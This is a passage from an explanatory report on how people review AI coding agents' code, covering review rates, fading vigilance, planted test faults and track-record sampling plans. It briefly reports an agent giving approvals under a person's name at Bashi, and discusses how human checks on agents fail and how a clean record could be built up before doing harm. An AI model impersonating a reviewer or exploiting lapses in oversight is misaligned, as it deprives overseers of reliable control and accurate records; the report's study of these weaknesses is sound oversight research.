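Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated part of AIDev. If reviewers were as strict as they say, few ag ​ents' changes should go unexamined.

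That figure combines projects with very different habits. For 9,616 of the agents' pull requests, the data also included human pull requests from the same repositories. In those repositories, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. In the remaining repositories, the agents' figure works out at about 74%. The data include no human pull requests from these, so we can't tell whether the projects neglected agents' work in particular or rarely recorded reviews for anyone.

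The next table covers only the shared repositories, and gives each kind of review as a share of all pull requests.

| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Adding the last two rows shows that a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But among pull requests with any recorded review, people reviewed only 8% of the agents' without AI reviewers, compared with 25% of the human ones.

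The comments differ more than the participation rates. Duma and colleagues used text rules to separate instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, from people's other comments. The rules agreed with manual labels in 96.5% of 800 test cases. Instructions to AI made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and less than 2% of human comments on people's pull requests.

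Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. By that measure, agents' code received less human feedback, the opposite of what the survey would lead one to expect. However, an instruction can also be a review comment. Someone who tells Copilot to fix a crash on empty files has probably read the code or tried it. If every instruction to an AI tool counts as feedback, the figures become 60 and 75 per 100, so agents' code still received less, but by a smaller margin.

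The remaining gap may have innocent explanations. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and a simple documentation fix gives a reviewer little to discuss. Their count of ordinary comments also includes brief ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so it measures how much people wrote more than how carefully they read.

### Longer conversations but fewer questions

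*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations that a human reviewer started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, which at first seems to show extra scrutiny.

The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is roughly one more comment for every five conversations. The count also includes the agents' own replies. In two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied to the human's opening comments. A human author who agrees with a comment may fix the line without replying.

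Some of the extra discussion had little to do with the quality of the code. In a pull request for the Agoric blockchain project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then explained that it could not create one. The conversation lasted 16 turns.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at reviewers' first comments. Attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, accounted for 31% of comments on human-written code but only 17% of those on agents' code. Comments that only suggested a change, without asking a question or identifying a weakness, made up 11.7% of comments on human-written code and 32.6% of those on agents' code.

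The survey and the records agree most closely on the kinds of comments reviewers make. Respondents said they would ask for clarification less often when AI had written the code, and both sets of GitHub records show that people's comments are more often instructions when the author is an agent. By contrast, maintainers normally want to hear a promising newcomer's reasons and correct any misunderstandings. Reviewers may find an agent's explanation less useful because it can be fluent but unreliable. But asking why a change is needed also helps reviewers understand it, so fewer questions could mean that less knowledge of the code spreads through the team.

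These results cover only conversations that somebody started, so they can't show how often people read agents' code without commenting. Zhong and colleagues also identified authors by account name, so they counted code as human-written if a person submitted it, even if an agent wrote it. This may have hidden part of the difference.

### The same code under a different label

Agents' pull requests differ from people's in many ways besides authorship, including their size, purpose and sponsor. Researchers can remove those differences by showing participants the same code and changing only the stated author.

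The largest such experiment found no clear effect. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others wrong, and the surrounding code was either simple or complex.

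The label had no statistically supported effect on whether participants made the right decision, but complexity did. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label may have had a small effect that the experiment missed, but with this many people, an effect as large as the gaps in the survey would probably have been visible. The result also gives some support to basing the level of scrutiny on the change itself, because complexity misled reviewers whichever label they saw.

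An earlier experiment did find a bias against machines. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 60 real pull requests to 37 computer science students in a brain scanner. Each student saw a profile of the supposed author, who was a man, a woman or a machine, and then saw the pull request for 25 seconds. Students were less likely to accept a pull request when it was labelled as a machine's work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes the difference as small.

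The time limit may partly explain this result. Nobody can check much code in 25 seconds, so the students may have relied more on the author's profile than a reviewer at work would. The supposed machine author was also an automated repair tool of a kind that predates today's language models, so the students had good reason to expect less of it than of a current coding agent.

When students had more time, the label seemed to affect where they looked. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which ten students had up to ten minutes to review each of six patches. Their acceptance rates and review times did not differ significantly between patches labeled as human-written and those labeled as machine-written. But eye tracking showed that they spent more effort on the tests when the patch was labeled as machine-written, and more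 on the patched code when it was labeled as human-written. Survey respondents described a similar shift toward tests, although ten students are too few to establish that the shift is common.

Knowing that AI wrote the code may also help people repair it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded the eye movements and edits of 28 participants as they checked and fixed code. Participants often failed to recognize AI-written code unless told, and those who knew where it came from were better at finding and repairing its faults.

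This does not contradict the larger experiment, because the tasks were different. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study could search, run and edit the code, so they could act on a warning. Those in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to accept or reject a revision. A label may lead people to check more without making them better at a quick yes-or-no decision. Testing this properly would require giving professional reviewers whole pull requests from a current agent and time to run the code, then counting the faults they found under each label.

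### How the survey, records and experiments can all be right

A reviewer who would block a doubtful AI-written change has no effect on one that a teammate merges unread. The survey may also have missed many of the people who merge code without reading it, since one of its mailing lists consisted of developers who had left review comments. The strict answers and the unreviewed merges could therefore come largely from different people.

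People may also be less strict at work than on a questionnaire. A reviewer who insists on resolving every doubt delays a colleague and leaves other pull requests waiting, whereas a respondent who says the same on a questionnaire delays no one. In the same survey, 77.8% said that the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents may sincerely believe in the higher standard but rarely have time to apply it. Because the survey was anonymous, Rahman and colleagues could not compare respondents' answers with their review histories.

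The records can make reviewers look more careless than they are. In Duma and colleagues' data, someone who reads every line and approves without a comment looks the same as someone who reads nothing, and both count as "no review". A sponsor may also have read the agent's code in an editor before opening the pull request. This probably happens more with agents than with human authors, because the person directing an agent is often the first to read its work. If so, comparing recorded reviews understates how much human attention agents' code receives. Records can also overstate human attention, as at Bashi, where an agent gave approvals under a person's name.

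The experiments leave out much of what worried reviewers in the survey. In real projects, code labeled as AI-written often comes with tests written by the same agent and a sponsor who may not understand the code. Respondents also gave more weight to the size of a change when AI had written it. When an experiment holds these factors constant, the label alone may have little effect. Reviewers' lower trust would then be mostly a response to problems they have learned to expect from AI-written pull requests.

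On that reading, a small AI-written change with a knowledgeable sponsor and independent tests should lose most of its disadvantage. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cautions that demanding extra checks regardless of the evidence a contributor has supplied could waste reviewers' time and penalize sound work. But a team that stopped labeling AI-written code would lose a warning that takes little effort and may help people decide what to check, especially when they have time to act on it.

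The warning is also likely to become less useful as AI writes more of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. At the software company where about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, reviewers could no longer use the label to choose which few to read most closely.

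## Whether human scrutiny lasts

All four views of code review depend on someone carefully reading at least some changes for months or years. Experiments on attention give reason to doubt that people can keep this up. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss a problem the longer they keep checking, the more reliable a machine has been, and the rarer the problem is. Recent studies of people who approve coding agents' work found similar changes in behavior, though none shows how many faults reviewers miss in real projects.

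### Why people miss what is in front of them

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were failing to spot German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). In Mackworth's laboratory version of the job, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. They had to report each time it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

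Shalev notes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A phone message mid-session also sharply improved performance, but warning volunteers beforehand that one stretch would be especially dangerous made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025) add in *The vigilance decrement* that feedback on performance could also reduce the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people monitor something for a long time. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or only less willing to report a doubtful one. The National Academies chapter favors the second explanation for most tasks, and Klein and Feltmate describe recent challenges to the idea that ability declines. The difference matters for code review because a reviewer who no longer notices an odd line needs a rest, but a reviewer who notices it and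 says nothing needs a reason to speak up.

Mackworth's half-hour figure does not apply directly to code reviewers, because the clock hand's double jump is over in a moment, while a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. In some complex monitoring tasks, where people watched six to 36 sources of signals for several hours, the decline in detection was small or absent, although they still missed many signals.

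Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it has usually been right. In the classic 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do several flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

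Rest may do little to reduce complacency, because complacency comes from the machine's good record as well as from tiredness. Better coding agents could even make it worse. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case, in which operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance that anything will go wrong.

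People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated luggage X-rays for tools. Chen and Howe report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that the volunteers missed four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

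Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

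*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on this problem. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say one was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

Most of these experiments used target rates between 2% and 5%, and serious faults in AI-written code may be about as rare. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a similar share of agents' merged changes needed a fix. If models improve and faults become rarer, reviewers may become more likely to miss each one that remains. Suppose the share of changes with a serious fault falls from 4% to 2%, but reviewers then miss 60% of those faults instead of 40%. The share of changes with a missed fault would fall from 1.6% to 1.2%, a drop of a quarter. It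 would have fallen by half if reviewers had still missed 40%.

Those miss rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People in search experiments know what they are looking for, such as a tool or a letter T, but a code reviewer often has to work out what would count as a fault. Reviewers also find plenty of small things to comment on, which may keep them reading when serious faults are rare.

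### What changed for 400 reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of fading scrutiny in the AIDev data. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reviews compared |
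|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |

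The approval rates look low because many reviews contain only comments and no verdict. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, and reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That comparison pools reviews by month rather than following each person, and there were few reviews of human work by July.

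Three explanations remain. Reviewers may have become used to agents' code and stopped reading it closely, which is habituation. They may have had so much code to review that they reviewed it less carefully. Or the code may have deserved more approvals. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits best, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed did not comment less.

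This is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems, because justified trust would produce much the same pattern. A reviewer who still reads every line but finds fewer problems will also approve more and comment less.

The longer wait fits the workload explanation, since changes that sit in a queue take longer to get a verdict. But the wait runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes time when nobody was reading the change. A wait could be long because the reviewer spent the whole morning on the change, or because they left it overnight and then read it for two minutes. The link between longer waits and more approvals was also too weak to distinguish from chance.

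The trust may be justified too, because all four main products received updates during 2025. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues argue against a general improvement, since a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of them had no more than about 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

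Data on code quality could settle much of this. Suppose 4% of the changes that a group of reviewers approved early on turned out to have a serious fault. If the rate for their later approvals was 4% or less, the extra approvals did little harm. If it was 8%, the reviewers were missing more, the agents' code had become worse, or both. Yu and colleagues had no measure of quality, but someone could match each reviewer's approvals with the later fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced, though a careless team may also find fewer of its faults afterward.

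*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, examined whether reviewers' comments showed fading attention. It measured the variety of vocabulary in 10,104 comments, how unpredictable their wording was, how often they referred to specific code and whether they asked for something concrete. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of these four measures declined steadily. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

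This counts slightly against the idea that reviewers were rubber-stamping (approving without real inspection). But the analysis covers only written comments, so it misses approvals given without comment, where rubber-stamping would be most likely. The follow-up also confirms the rise in approvals, but it isn't an independent replication because it uses the same 11,429 reviews by the same 400 people and shares two authors with the earlier paper. It describes the shift as small, with an average rise about a quarter as large as the typical variation in how much individual reviewers changed.

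### One dangerous command

An Anthropic experiment measured how often people miss dangers when approving commands, rather than when reviewing code. Claude Code traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command, such as one that deletes files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers whom a research company paid to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

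About 17% of testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw one after 50 or more prompts. This looks like declining vigilance or habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command.

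The testers were responding to permission prompts rather than reviewing code. A prompt interrupts someone in the middle of a task and usually needs an answer within seconds, whereas a reviewer opens a pull request in order to examine it. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a careless approval could not damage their own work. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, which may have made some more careful and others keener to finish.

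Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the figures when it announced that this check would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had a commercial reason to show that people review those prompts badly. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it conceded that the automated check is arguably a step backward for anyone who examines every action carefully.

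In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The earlier post put the rate at 7% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". A low rejection rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

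The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than prompts, and they describe something the user wants and can judge. Changing course at that stage also takes little work. People therefore seem able to push back on an agent when they get a real choice. But many of those users probably just preferred another approach, so the 39% does not show that users would catch dangerous plans 13 times as often as dangerous commands.

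Suppose 20 serious faults reach people who catch them at the rates in Anthropic's experiment.

| Catch rate | Faults caught | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1 | 19 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of faults caught falls by more than two thirds, but the number missed rises by only about a seventh, because people were already missing most of them. A remedy that only restored people's early performance would catch two or three more faults out of 20.

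Fading attention would do more damage where review starts out well. If a careful code reviewer caught 60% of serious faults at first and then lost the same proportion of catches, the rate would drop to about 18%. Out of 20 serious faults, the reviewer would miss about 16 instead of 8. Teams with good reviewers therefore have the most to gain from keeping them alert, but few teams know their catch rate.

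### Rotation and shorter sessions

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of agents' pull requests. They did not test this, and their data suggest a difficulty. Among people who had reviewed several products, approval rates rose by roughly nine percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. The numbers are small, but if people become more lenient toward agents in general, moving a reviewer from one product to another won't restore their attention. The reviewer would need to spend time on human-written code, which is hard to arrange where agents write nearly everything. Whoever takes over may also know less about that part of the program.

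Another of their suggestions is to inspect the work of any reviewer who approves many changes in a row. A long run of approvals is poor evidence of carelessness by itself. If 97% of changes deserve approval, a reviewer who never makes a mistake still has about a 54% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. The inspection would be more useful if a second person reread a random sample of the approved changes and counted the faults the reviewer missed.

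Monitoring the wording of comments looks less promising. A program in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* classified a reviewer's comments as earlier or later with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". Even a correct classification would not show that the reviewer had become careless.

There is better laboratory evidence for reviewing fewer changes in one sitting. According to the National Academies chapter, at least half of the eventual decline in performance on vigilance tasks usually happens within 15 minutes. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Anthropic's results suggest that the number of decisions may matter as well as the time. A team could therefore limit how many agent-written changes a person approves before doing something else. This differs from splitting each change into smaller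 pull requests, which would add approvals.

The timing of a review may matter too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a medical system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is ending. A reviewer can easily check a login change in the morning, with nothing else open, instead of between meetings at the end of the day. But breaks and good timing cannot make faults more common, and reviewers may still believe that the agent is usually right.

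Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list studies in which people kept missing rare targets despite a forced delay before answering, a video camera recording them, or a display of the areas they had not yet looked at. Requiring reviewers to keep a pull request open for ten minutes would probably work no better.

The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed. Chen and Howe point to earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Two people who each catch half of all faults would together catch three quarters only if their misses were unrelated, so a team that requires two approvals may get less from the second than it expects.

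### Planting faults on purpose

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection, which many countries require, uses software to insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a traveler's bag. When the screener flags it, the software immediately shows that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to take more training.

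Becker and colleagues tested whether fake targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary displays, only 10% of which contained one. In one version of the task, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and showed students where it was after they answered. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

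Planting targets mostly helped students find similar ones. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. In one experiment, students found the less often planted letter 69.9% of the time with the extra displays and 66.9% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. A software team that planted only missing checks for empty files might therefore help its reviewers find that kind of bug but few others.

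Evidence from real airports is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the effect is or whether it lasts.

Planted targets can also make people raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, Chen and Howe compared two people reading every image with one person reading each image plus many planted targets, for the same total work. The planted targets raised both correct detections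 and false alarms, with no convincing sign that people had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

That trade-off may be more acceptable in software. A false alarm in breast screening can frighten a patient and lead to further tests, but one in code review usually takes only a question and a reply to resolve. A team might accept several needless questions about a change to the login code to catch one more real fault. On routine changes, though, the extra questions could quickly use up the time that agents save.

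Planting enough faults to change what reviewers expect would take a lot of work. If 2 in 100 changes contain a serious fault, a team would have to add about nine faulty changes to every 100 to bring the share to 10%. Reviewers would then spend about a twelfth of their time on planted changes. The team would also have to ensure that no planted fault could merge, for example by having the merge gate reject it whatever the reviewer decides. Volunteer maintainers, who already have too much to read, would have good reason to object.

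A smaller number of planted faults could still measure how well review is working, which approval rates and comment counts cannot do. The measurement would be rough at first. If a reviewer caught 10 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Combining a team's results would narrow the range and avoid judging individuals on a few cases.

How the team reports those results also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made them even less willing to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers who are told after each sound approval that they were right might likewise become less willing to report faults. It would make more sense to tell reviewers about every planted fault they missed and summarize their routine approvals only occasionally.

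### Asking people less often

Teams can also ask for fewer approvals and save them for decisions that matter. This works well with risk-based review, which makes faults more common among the changes people read. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault. If reviewers read them all, 2% of the changes they read contain a fault. Suppose instead that a risk score selects 100 changes containing 12 of the 20 faults, the same proportions as in the example from Meta. Reviewers then read a tenth as many changes, and 12% of those contain a fault.

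The other eight faults would reach the project without any person having looked for them. Whether reviewing only the smaller set is worthwhile depends on how much better people do with it. Reviewers who catch 17% of the faults in all 1,000 changes stop 3.4 faults, so they would have to catch at least 28% of the faults in the smaller set to do as well. If fatigue from reading all 1,000 changes had cut their catch rate to 5%, just over 8% in the smaller set would be enough.

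Approving a plan also makes one decision count for more, since a person can object before the agent has written anything. The users who reject 39% of Claude's plans evidently do this. But a sound plan does not guarantee sound code. An agent can follow a sensible plan for a new login page and still fail to limit password attempts, and only someone who reads or tests the result will find out.

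## How far a track record should earn lighter review

A team can also ask for fewer approvals by letting authors earn lighter review, as people already do informally with colleagues whose changes have rarely caused trouble. The idea is appealing for coding agents because they can build up a track record, the known outcomes of their earlier changes, far faster than a person can. But a clean record is weaker evidence than most people would guess, and anyone planning to do harm has good reason to build one first.

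### What a run of clean changes proves

An author who has made 300 changes without a fault may still have a fault rate above zero. Someone who makes one faulty change in 500 on average has a 55% chance of making 300 changes with no faults.

Statisticians therefore ask how high the fault rate could be before such a clean run became unlikely. If the rate is p and faults occur independently, the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

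By this rule, it takes 300 clean changes to support a claim that the fault rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.01%. The team at Bashi AI merged 786 pull requests in about twelve weeks. At that pace, it would take the team roughly nine years to merge 30,000.

The upper bound on an agent's failure rate is a cautious figure, higher than the best guess. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for deciding when agents may act unattended, considers an agent with ten clean runs, which cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the eleventh run has a one in twelve chance of failing, so the best guess is about 8%. That guess is probably good enough for typo fixes, but a team that lets an agent change payment code should plan for the upper bound.

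Even a low failure rate per change can also make at least one failure nearly certain over many changes. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will fail about five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore advises operators to decide how many failures they can tolerate per quarter and work backward from that number.

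One fault weakens a record but does not make it worthless. If one of the 300 changes had been faulty, the upper bound on the fault rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. The author would need about 475 changes in total, with no further faults, to bring it back below 1%.

Restarting the count after every fault is less strict than it sounds, because it lets an agent try again without limit. An agent whose true fault rate is 1% has about a 5% chance of completing any particular run of 300 changes without a fault. If it can keep trying, it will eventually succeed, after about 1,900 changes on average. Keeping a separate count for each kind of change creates a similar problem. With 20 kinds, an agent that errs 1% of the time on all of them will, on average, pass one at the first attempt by luck. The team can demand a longer run for each kind, or accept that the 95% applies to each count separately.

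### What the record leaves out

These calculations assume that somebody finds every fault. If people find only a fraction d of them, the upper bound becomes about 3/(nd), because a clean-looking change may contain a fault that everyone missed.

| Share of faults found | Upper bound after 300 apparently clean changes | Changes needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
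| 13.6% | about 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 20% | 6,000 |

In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. Code reviewers may do much better, and users will report some of the faults that reviewers miss, but those reports take time. The faults in the November experiment by Patel, Liao and colleagues had typically gone unnoticed for about three months, so last week's changes should hardly count toward a track record yet.

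Vets have a well-developed version of this calculation because they often need to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease using tests that miss some infected animals. A review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describes the usual method. Investigators choose a low infection rate, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their tests would be to find nothing if the disease were present at that rate.

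A software team could do the same. Suppose it could not accept faults in 2% of an author's changes, and tests with planted faults suggest that its reviewers catch half of them. An author with that fault rate would still have a 37% chance of submitting 100 changes without reviewers finding a fault, so 100 is too few. Vets also learn more by testing the animals most likely to be infected. Similarly, a team may learn more from a careful audit of an agent's hardest changes than from a much longer list of easy approvals.

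Good reviewers can also make an agent's track record misleading. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes and a reviewer corrects faults in ten of them before the merge. The merged code has no faults, but without the reviewer those ten changes would have been merged with theirs. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out, the clean record in such a case is evidence about the reviewer, yet the team would be using it to justify removing the reviewer.

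The record therefore has to cover what the agent first submitted, including changes that people rejected or left pending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves all of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting the time range or the target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat a serious error if left alone. The book also criticizes a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes, because no measurement supports that threshold.

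Correction rates are more informative than approval rates, but they also depend on the reviewer's attention. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent more autonomy in each skill separately when people rarely need to correct its output. It acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Later reverts and fixes can help distinguish the two, as they can with rising approval rates.

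### Dodge's sampling plan

In 1943, the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for deciding when factories could inspect fewer of the goods coming off a production line. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan. Inspectors check every item until they have found i good ones in a row. After that, they check only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. As soon as they find a faulty one, they return to checking every item.

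If the fault rate is p, the share of items that inspectors check in the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

Suppose a team applies the plan to an agent's changes, with i = 50 and f = 0.1. The team reads every change until 50 in a row are clean, then reads a random tenth of the changes that follow.

| True fault rate | Share of changes checked | Faulty changes that get through, as a share of all changes |
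|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The plan is attractive because nobody has to know the fault rate. An agent that makes more mistakes automatically gets more review, and with these settings the share of faulty changes that get through averages at most about 2.2%, whatever the agent's steady fault rate. A good agent also leaves full review quickly. An agent with a 1% fault rate needs about 65 changes on average to produce 50 clean ones in a row, compared with about 240 for an agent with a 5% fault rate.

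However, the plan reacts slowly when an agent gets worse. Suppose an agent is on light review when its fault rate rises from 1% to 5%. On average, it will submit another 200 changes before a reviewer checks a faulty one. About ten of those changes will be faulty, and nine will have been merged unread.

Dodge's calculation assumes that the chance of a fault stays constant and that one faulty item doesn't make the next more or less likely to be faulty. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) calls these conditions statistical control. Coding agents can easily violate both. For example, if someone adds a wrong sentence to an instruction file, an agent may make the same mistake in eight changes in a row. If reviewers check one change in ten at random, there is a 43% chance that they check none of the eight.

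The plan also assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they caught only 13.6% of faults, an agent with a 5% fault rate would have 14% of its changes reviewed instead of 59%, and almost all its faults would get through. Each missed fault would also count toward the clean run that earns lighter review, so fewer later changes would be checked.

Code is harder to sort into good and bad than most factory products. According to *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), an inspector using Dodge's plan has to classify each unit as either "defective" or "nondefective". A confusing variable name and a missing password check are both problems, but only the missing check should send the agent back to full review. A team would have to define in advance what counts as a defect, and probably keep separate counts for different kinds of change.

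Later statisticians changed the rule for what happens after a fault, partly because sudden returns to full inspection were disruptive. In one version, inspectors return to checking everything only if they find a second fault soon after the first. In another, when they find a faulty item, they check the rest of the batch it came from. That version suits software because the unread changes are still in the project's history. A reviewer who finds a faulty change can go back to the nine that nobody read and revert any that have the same problem.

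A stricter version by Belyaev lengthens the clean run an author still needs each time a fault is found during full inspection. With i = 50, an author whose fault rate is 2% or higher would eventually stay under full review permanently. This prevents a mediocre agent from repeatedly earning light review through lucky streaks.

### When the model is updated

A sampling plan applies to changes from one steady source, and a model update replaces that source. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked trust scores across successive releases of open chat models and concluded that nobody should assume a score carries over to a later release without measuring it again. It recommends a new measurement after any change to the model's weights, size or instruction training, or even to the template that formats its conversations. The study covers chat models, so it does not show how much an update changes the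 reliability of a coding agent.

A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the user may not know that anything has changed. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) calls the result the "it got worse overnight" failure, and proposes that any version change should make the earlier evidence expire and trigger new checks. That is only possible if the supplier announces updates or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

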